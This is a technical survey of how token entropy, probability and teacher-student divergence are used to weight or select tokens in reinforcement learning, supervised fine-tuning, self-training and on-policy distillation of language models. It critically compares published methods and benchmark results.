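In a correct answer, the upper clipping limit hardly matters for a confident token, because a probability of 0.99 can rise by only 1%. A token at 0.3 can rise to 0.384 before it reaches DAPO's limit of 1.28, so a higher limit gives it more room to rise. In a wrong answer, the lower limit restricts how far a confident token's probability can fall. If the model states a correct fact with a probability of 0.99 and then makes an arithmetic mistake, one round of training could lower the fact's probability to 0.79 with a lower limit of 0.8, but only to 0.89 with a limit of 0.9.

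Liu, Wang and colleagues also rank tokens within each answer instead of across the batch. The model is confident throughout some answers, and a batch-wide cut-off at the 80th percentile could label as few as 4.34% of their tokens as uncertain. The original mask would then drop nearly all the tokens in those answers, including the ones where the model makes a decision.

Liu, Wang and colleagues found that training collapsed when they removed the KL penalty altogether, although Wang, Yu and colleagues trained without one. Archer's experiments started with models that had already been extensively fine-tuned, while the mask's started with base models. Earlier work that Liu, Wang and colleagues cite argues that only base models can usually do without the penalty. Using the mask with no KL penalty on confident tokens may therefore be riskier for a model that has already learned to reason.

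Another way to encourage variety is to reward the model for high entropy at every token. Wang, Yu and colleagues argue against this because it also disturbs the majority of tokens, which the model predicts confidently. When Wang, Xu and colleagues added this reward to GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was four points lower than with GRPO alone.

### What to do with uncertain tokens in wrong answers

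The methods mostly agree that an uncertain token in a correct answer deserves at least its full gradient. They disagree about wrong answers.

Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, argue for a smaller penalty. A failed answer may have gone wrong anywhere, so the reward gives little reason to blame one particular uncertain choice. They leave correct answers alone and multiply each token's loss in the wrong ones by

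w = exp(−α · sum of h up to and including that token)

where h is the token's entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and α is 0.5. Because the sum runs along the answer, the discount accumulates. The vocabulary has about 151,600 tokens, whose logarithm is 11.9. If entropy averaged 0.3 nats, w would be about 0.28 after 100 tokens and 0.02 after 300. A confident token late in a wrong answer would then get almost no penalty, while an uncertain one near the start would get nearly the full one. In effect, this rule discounts by position more than by uncertainty.

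Their results don't settle the question. On the school word problems of GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter model finished at 0.846 with and without the discount. The 1.5-billion-parameter model finished at 0.686 with the discount and 0.660 without it, but the confidence interval on each score is about ±0.04, and the discounted run was 30 steps longer. In a separate test, they gave more weight to tokens that followed uncertain ones, in correct and wrong answers alike, and finished at 0.634, which is within the interval around the 0.660 score. They report that the discount cut the variance of the training reward by a factor of 3.6 at 3B. At 1.5B the variance was higher with the discount, and the paper lists the same variance for plain GRPO at both sizes, which looks like a copying error.

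*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* argues the opposite, that a wrong answer most likely went wrong at an uncertain choice, so the penalty belongs there. To test this, the paper sorted tokens into four kinds, by whether the answer was correct and whether the token's entropy was above the average for its group of answers. It then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one kind at a time and tracked its accuracy on AIME 2024.

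Training on confident tokens in correct answers improved accuracy at first but soon stalled. It took 5.5 times as many steps as training on uncertain tokens in correct answers to reach the same average accuracy. In wrong answers, training on the uncertain tokens converged about 1.5 times as fast as training on the confident ones and reached a higher average accuracy. This supports penalising uncertain tokens, though the evidence comes from one model and 30 test questions.

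The paper's method, HAPO, is much milder than these experiments. It increases the size of the advantage for tokens with above-average entropy and reduces it for the rest. The sign of the advantage still depends on whether the answer was correct. At the published settings, the change is at most 10% of the advantage.

HICRA, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, changes the advantage of planning tokens only. It adds 20% of the advantage's absolute value, which multiplies the reward for planning in a correct answer by 1.2 and the penalty in a wrong answer by 0.8. The next table compares the multipliers for each method. "Key" tokens are the planning tokens for HICRA and the uncertain tokens for the other methods.

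| Method | Key token, correct answer | Other token, correct answer | Key token, wrong answer | Other token, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-20% mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| HAPO | Up to 1.1 | Down to 0.9 | Up to 1.1 | Down to 0.9 |
| HICRA | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Chawla and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Falls along the answer | Falls along the answer |

HICRA beat GRPO by an average of 4.1 points over six mathematics benchmarks on Qwen3-4B-Base, but by only 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it lost on two of the six. Comparing HICRA with GRPO cannot show whether the gain depends on choosing planning phrases or whether a lighter penalty on any common phrase would work as well.

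Deng and colleagues weighted whole answers rather than tokens, favouring either answers with low perplexity, which the model predicted well, or answers with high perplexity. Favouring low-perplexity answers gave higher accuracy, while favouring high-perplexity answers raised the share of defective responses, such as garbled text or mixed languages, from about 3% to about 7%. An answer that is hard to predict throughout is often a bad one, so favouring uncertain answers can do harm even if favouring uncertain tokens within an answer helps.

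## Fine-tuning on text written by others

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the example answers come from people or another model, so confident conflicts are more common than in reinforcement learning, where the model samples its own text. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that a mathematics model gave an average probability of 76% to tokens it had sampled itself and 71% to tokens from expert solutions.

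Confident conflicts probably account for some of that gap. Weighting each token's loss by either the token's probability or the entropy of the model's prediction reduces the push towards conflicting labels.

### Weighting each token by its own probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by q, the probability the model gives that token, and treats q as a constant in the backward pass. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) justify this in *On the Generalization of SFT* by rewriting supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as reinforcement learning. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.01, it would sample that label about once in 100 draws, so each match needs a weight of 100, or 1/q, to recover the SFT gradient. Wu and colleagues attribute excessively large gradients and poor generalisation to this weight. Multiplying the loss by q cancels it.

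The argument for DFT is weaker than it looks. The label is sampled less often by the same factor that increases its weight, so the two effects cancel on average. Li, He and colleagues point out that this factor does not make the gradient on the logits unbounded. The derivation also concerns whole answers, while DFT weights single tokens. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole answers by their probability, accuracy was 15.75%, about the same as the 15.92% before training. Even if every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, so weighting by it makes the gradient almost zero.

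DFT's results are still striking. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
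| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |

DFT did better at all four learning rates tested, so a badly chosen rate does not explain the gap. After DFT, the model gave more tokens in the training text very high or very low probabilities. The tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". This fits the earlier result that a probability weight drives the model towards the single most common continuation.

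### Weighting by entropy to limit forgetting

Fine-tuning on one subject often damages abilities the model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Diao and colleagues suspected that confident conflicts cause it. These are tokens where the model confidently predicts something other than the training text. In a pilot, they masked the loss on tokens in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability, and forgetting almost disappeared. They didn't test masking equally unlikely tokens with high entropy, so the pilot shows that the masked tokens matter but not that entropy is the right way to find them.

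Their method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), replaces the mask with a soft weight equal to the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens divided by ln 20. The next table compares how strongly each method pushes up the label's logit in four simple cases.

| Position | Probability of the label | SFT | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| Even split between two options | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.116 |
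| Even split between twenty options | 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.048 | 0.950 |
| Confident conflict | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

EAFT and DFT both remove nearly all of the gradient where the model confidently predicts a different token from the one in the text. At high-entropy positions, EAFT keeps the full gradient, while DFT removes 95% of it.

Diao and colleagues generated 19,000 correct solutions with Qwen3-235B and fine-tuned three much smaller instruction-tuned models on them for ten epochs. Their mathematics score averages two AIME competitions and GSM8K. The general score averages MMLU, IF-Eval and CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of which noun a pronoun refers to.

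| Model | Score | Before | SFT | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| GLM4-9B | General | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

EAFT did not improve on SFT in mathematics for any of the models, but it preserved more of their general ability. On Qwen3-4B, general scores fell by 1.0 points with EAFT and 4.6 with SFT. On Qwen2.5-32B, they fell by 1.1 and 3.2. Diao and colleagues say the method does not aim to beat SFT on the target task.

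The 32B result is the most convincing of the three because SFT raised that model's mathematics score by 22.7 points. EAFT kept 21.7 of those points and lost about a third as much general ability as SFT did. Qwen3-4B gained only about one point from either method, so not fine-tuning it would have been almost as good. Nearly all of EAFT's advantage on that model came from one test, CLUEWSC, where SFT fell by 10.7 points and EAFT by 1.5. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem moves the mathematics average by 1.1 points, and the smaller differences in that row are weak evidence.

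The pattern held in two other subjects. On medical questions, SFT scored 73.6 and EAFT 73.7, while general scores fell by 4.8 with SFT and 1.6 with EAFT. On a test of calling software tools, SFT scored 61.4 and EAFT 60.8, while general scores fell by 6.3 with SFT and 3.6 with EAFT. A hard mask that dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy also prevented forgetting, but it lowered the mathematics score to 65.60, against 69.27 for EAFT. The dropped tokens therefore included some the model needed. These were probably conflicts, since tokens the model predicts confidently and correctly contribute almost no gradient.

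DFT's results in the table don't fit well with the idea that confident conflicts are the main cause of forgetting. DFT shrinks the gradient from a confident conflict about a hundredfold, yet it forgot more than SFT on two of the three models. *PriFT* (2026) suggests this is because DFT recomputes its weights from the model as it trains, so tokens the model already favours move towards certainty and others stay suppressed. The model then drifts further from its pretrained state than it does under SFT. *PriFT* instead computes the weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model.

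*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) removes the ordinary loss on high-entropy tokens, the opposite of EAFT's choice, and also on tokens where the model has already moved far from a reference model. It argues that high-entropy tokens dominate the gradient when data are scarce. This is true relative to confident correct tokens, as the first and third rows of the push table show, but the comparison leaves out conflicts. The worry about scarce data is still reasonable, because ten passes over 19,000 examples give a model many chances to memorise which of twenty good words the author happened to choose, and EAFT gives those positions full weight.

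### Is the entropy weight held fixed?

The equation in Diao and colleagues' paper multiplies the entropy by the log-probability and does not mark the entropy as a constant. Li, He and colleagues also note that the gradient convention needs to be specified separately. A weight that is not held fixed can reverse the direction of the update, and a short calculation shows when this happens.

Take two options, with probability q on the label. If training also differentiates through the entropy H, the push on the label's logit, before dividing by ln 20, is

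(1 − q) × [H + q log q × log((1 − q)/q)]

The first term in the square brackets is the ordinary weighted push, and the second is negative whenever q is below one half. The two terms cancel at q ≈ 0.18, and below that value training would make the label even less likely.

Diao and colleagues probably held the weight fixed during backpropagation. They describe it as suppressing the gradient, and in their training curves the loss on low-entropy conflicts stayed level under EAFT. A push away from the label should have raised that loss. Implementations based on the equation should explicitly stop the gradient through the weight.

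### Why DFT leads in some comparisons and trails in others

In Diao and colleagues' tests, DFT scores 3.7 to 11.2 points below SFT in mathematics on all three models. In Li, He and colleagues' tests, it scores about 15 points above SFT on all three models and is the strongest method apart from their own. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, and Wang, Gu and colleagues also tested DFT as a baseline. The former used the same NuminaMath data as Wu and colleagues, and the latter used solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The benchmarks differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

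| Tested by | Model | Source of the answers | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 38.2 |
| Li, He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 15.5 | 32.8 |
| Li, He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | NuminaMath | 20.0 | 34.7 |
| Gan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 46.8 | 49.7 |
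| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Diao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B | 66.5 | 55.3 |

Li, He and colleagues used DFT's training data and benchmarks, so their result is more a solid replication than a test under new conditions. Over three training seeds on the 1.5B model, SFT scored 15.41 ± 0.44 and DFT scored 32.31 ± 0.92.

The sampling temperature may explain much of the variation. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, where even a little probability on bad tokens can cause errors. Suppose an answer has 100 positions where the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, and any wrong token ruins the answer. The model then avoids every error 37% of the time at a temperature of 1.0 and 95% of the time at 0.6. DFT sharpens the predictions during training, so it would help a lot at 1.0 and much less at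 0.6.

Several results fit this explanation:

- Wang, Gu and colleagues sampled at 0.6 and found no difference in mathematics between SFT and DFT. Wu and colleagues had found a gap of nine points on almost the same data, although with a smaller model.
- DFT's advantage was just as large when the model had written the training answers itself. Wu and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 100,000 problems and kept the correct ones. SFT on these answers reached 23.97 and DFT 35.43. Conflicts with outside text cannot account for that gap.
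- On MATH problems, DFT scored 64.9 in Wu and colleagues' tests and 64.4 in Gan and colleagues', but SFT scored 43.8 and 60.7. The baseline moved far more than the method did.

A direct test would score the same SFT and DFT models at several temperatures.

Temperature does not explain why DFT lost on the instruction-tuned models. The type of model and the source of the answers probably matter more. Qwen2.5-32B had to learn a new way of solving hard problems from a stronger model, and DFT gives little weight to tokens the model rates as unlikely. DFT produced about half of SFT's improvement. In Li, He and colleagues' programming tests, DFT also beat SFT on only one of three models, and on Qwen3-4B it scored 40.0 against SFT's 45.7.

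The two papers agree more about EAFT than about DFT. In Li, He and colleagues' mathematics tests, EAFT scored within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning on every model, as expected, since it does not aim to improve performance on the target task. There was also no forgetting for EAFT to prevent, because ordinary fine-tuning raised the general scores of all three base models.

### Reversing an update after training

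Li, He and colleagues object that DFT, EAFT and masks all use weights that are zero or positive, so they cannot reverse the push towards a label. If the model has already learned something harmful during fine-tuning, a later weight of zero stops reinforcing it but does not undo it.

Their alternative, SCALE, acts after training is over:

1. Fine-tune in the ordinary way with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones.
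2. Freeze both the original model and the addition.
3. Learn a multiplier for the addition's contribution at each token and in each module of the network. Zero switches the contribution off, a negative value reverses it and a value above 1 amplifies it.
4. Choose the multipliers solely to make the model's predictions less uncertain.

SCALE averaged 37.84 in mathematics on the 1.5B model, against 32.81 for DFT, and led by 6.1 and 1.9 points on the other two models. Reversal helped in mathematics. About 39% of the multipliers were negative while the 1.5B model solved problems, and replacing them with zero cut accuracy from 37.05 to 20.10. But in programming, blocking reversal in one set of multipliers raised accuracy by 2.85 points.

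These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Li, He and colleagues tried 42 ranges for the multipliers and reported the one that scored best on the evaluation benchmarks. They also acknowledge that their argument about weights does not prove impossibility, because shared parameters can still undo a learned feature indirectly. Some methods avoid the limit by subtracting the loss on tokens classified as harmful.

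The success of the fourth step is surprising, since it uses no information about whether an answer is right. Training the same multipliers with cross-entropy instead reached only 16.17, which is more evidence that sharper predictions score better on these benchmarks. According to the paper's analysis, sharpening should help when the model already favours the correct answer. With two options, let m be the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. Lowering entropy moves m away from zero, so it strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, even if that answer is wrong.

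### When the model is wrong and the label is right

EAFT has the same weakness. It protects the model's confident predictions, which is sensible only if they are usually right and the conflicting labels are mistakes or arbitrary choices. Diao and colleagues' examples of conflicting tokens include names such as "Jayden", which there is no reason to predict over any other name, but also rare technical terms and specialised knowledge that fine-tuning might be meant to teach.

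Factual questions test the assumption more directly. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They attribute this to DFT reinforcing the model's existing predictions, which fits the earlier result that a small weight trains a model mostly towards its own predictions.

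This experiment used DFT, but the push table suggests that EAFT would also struggle whenever the model is confident in a wrong fact. Diao and colleagues agree, advising against EAFT for correcting outdated facts and warning that it will preserve a base model's confident errors. Their medical test is inconclusive because SFT itself improved the score by only one point, which left few corrections for EAFT to miss.

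Yu and colleagues assume the opposite, that mistakes at low-entropy positions are the most worth correcting. In their example answer, "The answer is, umm essentially 5", the token that matters is the number. Weighting by entropy would instead emphasise "umm", which carries no information, and favouring unlikely labels would emphasise "essentially", which could just as well be "basically".

Their method, RankTuner, compares the label's rank R among the model's options with the rank a token sampled from the model would have on average, E[R]. The weight is

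w = 2^(f(E[R]) − f(R)), where f(x) = 1/log₂(x + 1)

For the confident conflict in the push table, R is 2 and E[R] is 1.01, so RankTuner's weight is 1.29, nearly 70 times EAFT's weight of 0.019. When twenty options are equally likely and the label falls in the middle, RankTuner's weight is close to 1. In the test with inserted noise, RankTuner's top 10% of tokens contained 26% of the noise, about half the share found with an entropy weight.

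RankTuner beat weights based on entropy or probability alone on mathematical reasoning, with several base models. This is evidence that many conflicts between the model's predictions and the labels are worth learning from in curated mathematics solutions, where the labels are mostly correct. The result would be a poor guide for messy data, because a wrong label at a position where the model is confident gets the same extra weight as a correction. Rank, like entropy and probability, cannot show whether the model or the label is wrong without outside information, such as a teacher model's predictions.

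### Uncertain questions in self-training

The problem is smaller when the training answers are known to be correct. In self-training, a model writes many answers to each question, an automatic check keeps the correct ones, and the model fine-tunes on those. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Based Adaptive Weighting for Self-Training*, weight whole questions by uncertainty. Their method, EAST, works as follows:

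1. Sample 128 answers to each question and group them by their final result.
2. Discard questions with no correct answer.
3. Compute the entropy h of the groups' shares.
4. Weight each question by hᵃ, divided by the average of hᵃ over all questions.

The weights average 1, so the method does not change the overall learning rate. The exponent a sets how strongly it favours uncertain questions. If one question's answers split 90/10 and another's split evenly among five results, the second gets about 5 times the weight of the first at a = 1 and about 120 times at a = 3. A question on which all 128 answers agree has zero entropy and gets zero weight, which is reasonable because the model has already learned it.

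Wang, Deng and colleagues tested this on two Llama models. The control weights each answer by its perplexity, a measure of confidence that does not depend on the other answers.

| Model and test | Before | Unweighted | Perplexity weight | EAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 46.2 | 50.1 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 28.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.8 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
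| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 50.4 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 51.2 |

EAST scored 1.0 to 1.7 points higher than unweighted self-training. The 1B results use the exponent with the highest test score, which biases them in EAST's favour. Two negative exponents, which give more weight to questions the model is sure about, also beat unweighted training on GSM8K, scoring 50.6 and 50.8. The gain from favouring uncertain questions is therefore probably about one point, but it is consistent and also appeared with two other training objectives that also use the wrong answers.

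### Raising entropy only where it is already high

Fine-tuning can also make a model overconfident, which leaves less variety for later reinforcement learning to work with. One possible fix is to add an entropy reward to the fine-tuning loss, and Wang, Gu and colleagues found that its effect depends on which tokens receive it. On science and general-knowledge questions outside the training subject, ordinary SFT averaged 51.3. Rewarding entropy on every token lowered this to 50.4, while rewarding it on only the 20% most uncertain tokens raised it to 52.3. Their explanation is that confident tokens often carry facts, such as names and numbers, and an entropy reward makes the model less certain of them. Uncertain tokens are more often words where the reasoning can branch, such as "wait" and "alternatively". The differences are only one or two points, but the ordering matches the finding in reinforcement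 learning that an entropy reward on every token can hurt.

Their full method, CurioSFT, keeps the ordinary loss on every token and adds a second loss. This pulls the model towards a flatter version of its own predictions, taken from a slowly updated copy of itself. Raising the temperature does the flattening, so the order of the options stays the same and implausible tokens gain little. The amount depends on the token's entropy H:

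increase in entropy = 0.5 / (1 + exp(−2(H − 1.2)))

The target entropy is only about 0.04 nats above the current entropy for a nearly certain token and 0.42 nats above it for a token at 2 nats, within limits on the temperature. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with these targets gave an average of 51.0 in mathematics, compared with 48.5 for SFT, and 54.2 in other subjects, compared with 51.3. After both models went through the same reinforcement learning, the mathematics scores were 58.7 with these targets and 53.7 with SFT.

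Wang, Gu and colleagues also ran a version with one fixed temperature for all tokens, which separates the effect of flattening from that of choosing where to flatten. This version scored 49.8 in mathematics and 52.2 on the other subjects. Adjusting the temperature to each token's entropy therefore accounted for about half of the gain in mathematics and about two-thirds of the gain on the other subjects.

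## Distillation and the confident errors that entropy misses

In fine-tuning, when a model confidently predicts something other than the label, nothing else shows whether the prediction or the label is wrong. Distillation adds a stronger teacher model, and the gap between its predictions and the small student's can reveal the student's confident errors.

### How on-policy distillation works

Older forms of distillation train the student on text the teacher wrote. In use, however, the student continues its own text, and its mistakes lead to contexts it never met in training. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch:

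1. The student generates an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the same answer and gives a probability to every possible next token at every position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The usual loss at each position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

δ = Σ P_S(k) log(P_S(k)/P_T(k))

Here P_S is the student's distribution and P_T is the teacher's. Suppose the student gives two options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. If the teacher gives the same probabilities, δ is zero. If the teacher gives 0.01 and 0.99, δ is 4.50. The student's entropy is 0.056 nats in both cases.

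### Four kinds of token

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *TIP*, sort tokens by these two quantities, the student's entropy and its divergence from the teacher.

| Student | Teacher | What there is to learn | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Disagrees | Correct an error or firm up weak knowledge | 40–52%, with the next row |
| Uncertain | Agrees | Stabilise a hesitant prediction | Included above |
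| Confident | Disagrees | Correct a confident error | 3–15% |
| Confident | Agrees | Almost nothing | 40–47% |

The boundary between confident and uncertain predictions is loose. One of the paper's examples of a confident error has an entropy of 0.40 nats, with 91% of the probability on the student's first choice.

### The ideal weight for one gradient step

To justify the scheme, Xu and colleagues ask which weights would lower the loss most in a single step. Let gₜ be the gradient from token t, G the gradient of the true loss, and η the learning rate. A weighted step moves the parameters by −η Σ wₜgₜ. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds β, the expected change in the loss is at most roughly

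Σ (−η wₜφₜ + ½ η²β wₜ²Mₜ)

The alignment φₜ is the dot product of G with the average of gₜ, and Mₜ is the average squared length of gₜ. The first term is the progress from moving downhill, and the second is the cost of taking a long step on a curved surface. Each token has its own term, so the best weight comes from setting that term's derivative to zero:

−ηφₜ + η²β wₜMₜ = 0, which gives wₜ = φₜ/(ηβMₜ)

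With this weight, the token lowers the bound by φₜ²/(2βMₜ).

Suppose ηβ = 1 and G has length 1. A token whose gradient has length 1 and always points along G gets a weight of 1. If the gradient points the same way but has length 0.1, then φ is 0.1, M is 0.01 and the weight is 10, so the token lowers the bound by the same amount. If the gradient has length 1 but is mostly noise, with φ = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 and the token lowers the bound by a hundredth as much. A small gradient is therefore no reason to drop a token if the gradient's direction is reliable.

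The derivation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- It considers one step only, and it minimises an upper bound on the loss, not the loss itself.
- It assumes a smooth loss with a known limit on its curvature.
- It ignores the products between different tokens' gradients. Tokens share parameters, so these products can be large. If 1,000 tokens had identical gradients, the true squared length of their sum would be 1,000 times what the formula counts, and the weights would be 1,000 times too big.
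- It needs the true gradient, which nobody has during training. Xu and colleagues argue qualitatively that alignment is near zero for tokens the student has already learned and positive for the rest.

The result supports dropping the tokens where a confident student and the teacher agree. It does not rank the other three kinds.

### Why entropy cannot find confident errors

Suppose a token's weight depends only on its entropy, starting near zero and rising as entropy rises. The 0.99/0.01 prediction has about 0.5% of the maximum entropy for a vocabulary of 151,600 tokens, so its weight is close to zero even when the teacher strongly disagrees. Changing the curve would not help, because any function of entropy gives a confident error the same weight as a correct prediction with the same entropy, and confident predictions are correct several times as often as they are wrong.

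The remedy is to combine the two quantities, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 within the batch:

s = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − δ)

A confident error with h = 0.02 and δ = 0.9 scores 0.90. An uncertain token with h = 0.8 and δ = 0.1 scores 0.82, and a token the student has already learned, with h = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, scores 0.03. Training keeps the highest-scoring tokens and averages the loss over them. The divergence adds no computation because it is already the loss.

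### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues trained three students on mathematics problems. The table shows the first, Qwen3-4B, which learned from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher that had been through reinforcement learning. To isolate confident errors, they ranked tokens by (1 − h) times the forward KL divergence, which is δ with its two distributions swapped.

| Tokens kept | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
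|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.7 | 21.9 | 19.4 |
| 50% by entropy | 78.6 | 23.8 | 20.7 |
| 20% by entropy | 74.1 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| 10% by entropy | 70.8 | 21.1 | 19.2 |
| 10% by divergence | 74.3 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| 10%, confident errors | 76.1 | 21.5 | 17.1 |
| 50% by combined score | 79.1 | 25.7 | 21.9 |
| 20% by combined score | 77.6 | 24.5 | 23.2 |
| Lowest 50% by combined score | 72.3 | 15.5 | 12.8 |

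On MATH-500, training on only the 10% of tokens that were confident errors nearly matched training on all tokens, while training on 10% selected by entropy fell 5.9 points short. The combined score beat entropy by 3.5 points when 20% of tokens were kept, but by only 0.5 points at 50%. This narrowing would be expected if selecting half the tokens by entropy still includes many of the confident errors.

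In the entropy rows, tokens were sampled with probability proportional to entropy, while for the combined score the top tokens were always chosen, so the 3.5-point difference may partly reflect the sampling. The KL divergences in the confident-error and divergence rows were also computed in opposite directions, so it is hard to attribute the difference between those rows to the low-entropy condition alone.

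The benchmarks are small. The 1.9-point gain from entropy selection amounts to about ten of the 500 MATH questions, and one AIME question is worth 3.3 points. The error bars, mostly between 0.6 and 1.5 points, show the spread across 16 sampled answers per question. Xu and colleagues mention no repeated training runs, so the bars don't show how much results would vary between runs. The pattern recurred with Llama models, where MATH-500 rose from 71.0 to 74.0 with half the tokens chosen by entropy and to 74.7 with the combined score. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student gained nothing from entropy selection but 1.1 points from the combined score.

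The memory saving is much clearer than the accuracy gain. Keeping half of the tokens cut the Qwen3 run's peak memory from 72 to 38 gigabytes.

Confident errors mattered most in planning. In the DeepPlanning benchmark, a model plans trips under personal constraints such as a budget or a diet. With a 14-billion-parameter teacher, a student trained on only the top 20% of tokens by the confident-error score satisfied 12.6% of these constraints, against 11.7% for a student trained on every token. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the scores were 13.6% and 12.8%, respectively. Xu and colleagues suggest that one confident mistake, such as booking a closed venue, can ruin a whole plan. Both gains are under one percentage point and were measured on a fifth of the benchmark's travel tasks.

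### The random-selection baseline

These experiments had no random-selection baseline. *DIAL-OPD* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) included one, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and two smaller students. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Tokens kept | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Random 40% | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| Combined score, 40% | 18.8 | 29.0 |
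| Random 20% | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Combined score, 20% | 16.3 | 25.7 |
| DIAL-OPD score, 40% | 24.7 | 35.4 |

The combined score clearly beat random selection at 20% but only narrowly at 40%, and it never reached the accuracy of training on all tokens. One reason may be that Zhao and colleagues used the sampled form of on-policy distillation, which takes less compute but gives a noisier signal at each position because the teacher supplies a probability only for the token the student generated.

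In an earlier test with the 0.6B student, training on random subsets of 40% to 90% of the tokens always beat full training on MATH-500, with the best subset scoring 38.4% against 30.2%. In the main comparison, however, a random 40% scored 33.7% on the same test and full training scored 35.9%, so it is doubtful that dropping tokens at random helps.

The DIAL-OPD score in the table, from Zhao and colleagues, measures disagreement as the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities for a token. This corrects a flaw in using their ratio. A student probability of 0.08 against a teacher's 0.8 gives the same ratio as 0.0001 against 0.001, but in the second case both models consider the token very unlikely. The difference is 0.72 in the first case and 0.0009 in the second. When Zhao and colleagues kept the 10% of tokens with the largest ratios, tokens that both models rated at 1%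 or less made up a fifth of the selection and half of the total signal. Replacing them raised MATH-500 accuracy from 25.6% to 38.4%.

### Why the usual loss barely corrects confident errors

The choice of loss also affects how much confident errors count. For two options, with student probability q and teacher probability r on the student's preferred option, the reverse KL pushes that option's logit down by

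q(1 − q) × [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(r/(1 − r))]

The forward KL pushes it down by q − r.

| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Push, reverse KL | Push, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.98 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.99 |

Under the reverse KL, the corrective gradient almost disappears as the student becomes more certain of its error. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) proves that, in general, the reverse KL gradient can approach zero while the student and teacher remain far apart, but the forward KL gradient vanishes only when they match. When Strauss and colleagues taught a student to use programming interfaces published after its release, the forward KL transferred the knowledge but the reverse KL did poorly. On tasks the student could already partly do, the reverse KL did as well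 or better.

This complicates the case for the combined score. Xu and colleagues also argue that confident errors combine a strong gradient with low curvature, but they derive this for the forward KL and train with the reverse KL. Selection probably helps for a simpler reason. In a full batch, the weak gradients that confident errors produce under the reverse KL are outweighed by thousands of stronger ones, and training on the errors alone removes those stronger gradients.

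*Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed the loss instead of the selection. In sampled distillation, the gradient on a token is the log-ratio of the student's and teacher's probabilities times one minus the student's probability. In the paper's main set-up, tokens with a student probability above 0.9 made up 72% of the text but received 2.4% of the gradient. The new loss makes the gradient equal to the difference between the two probabilities, which is also the DIAL-OPD score. If the student gives a token 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the gradient grows from 0.007 to 0.49.

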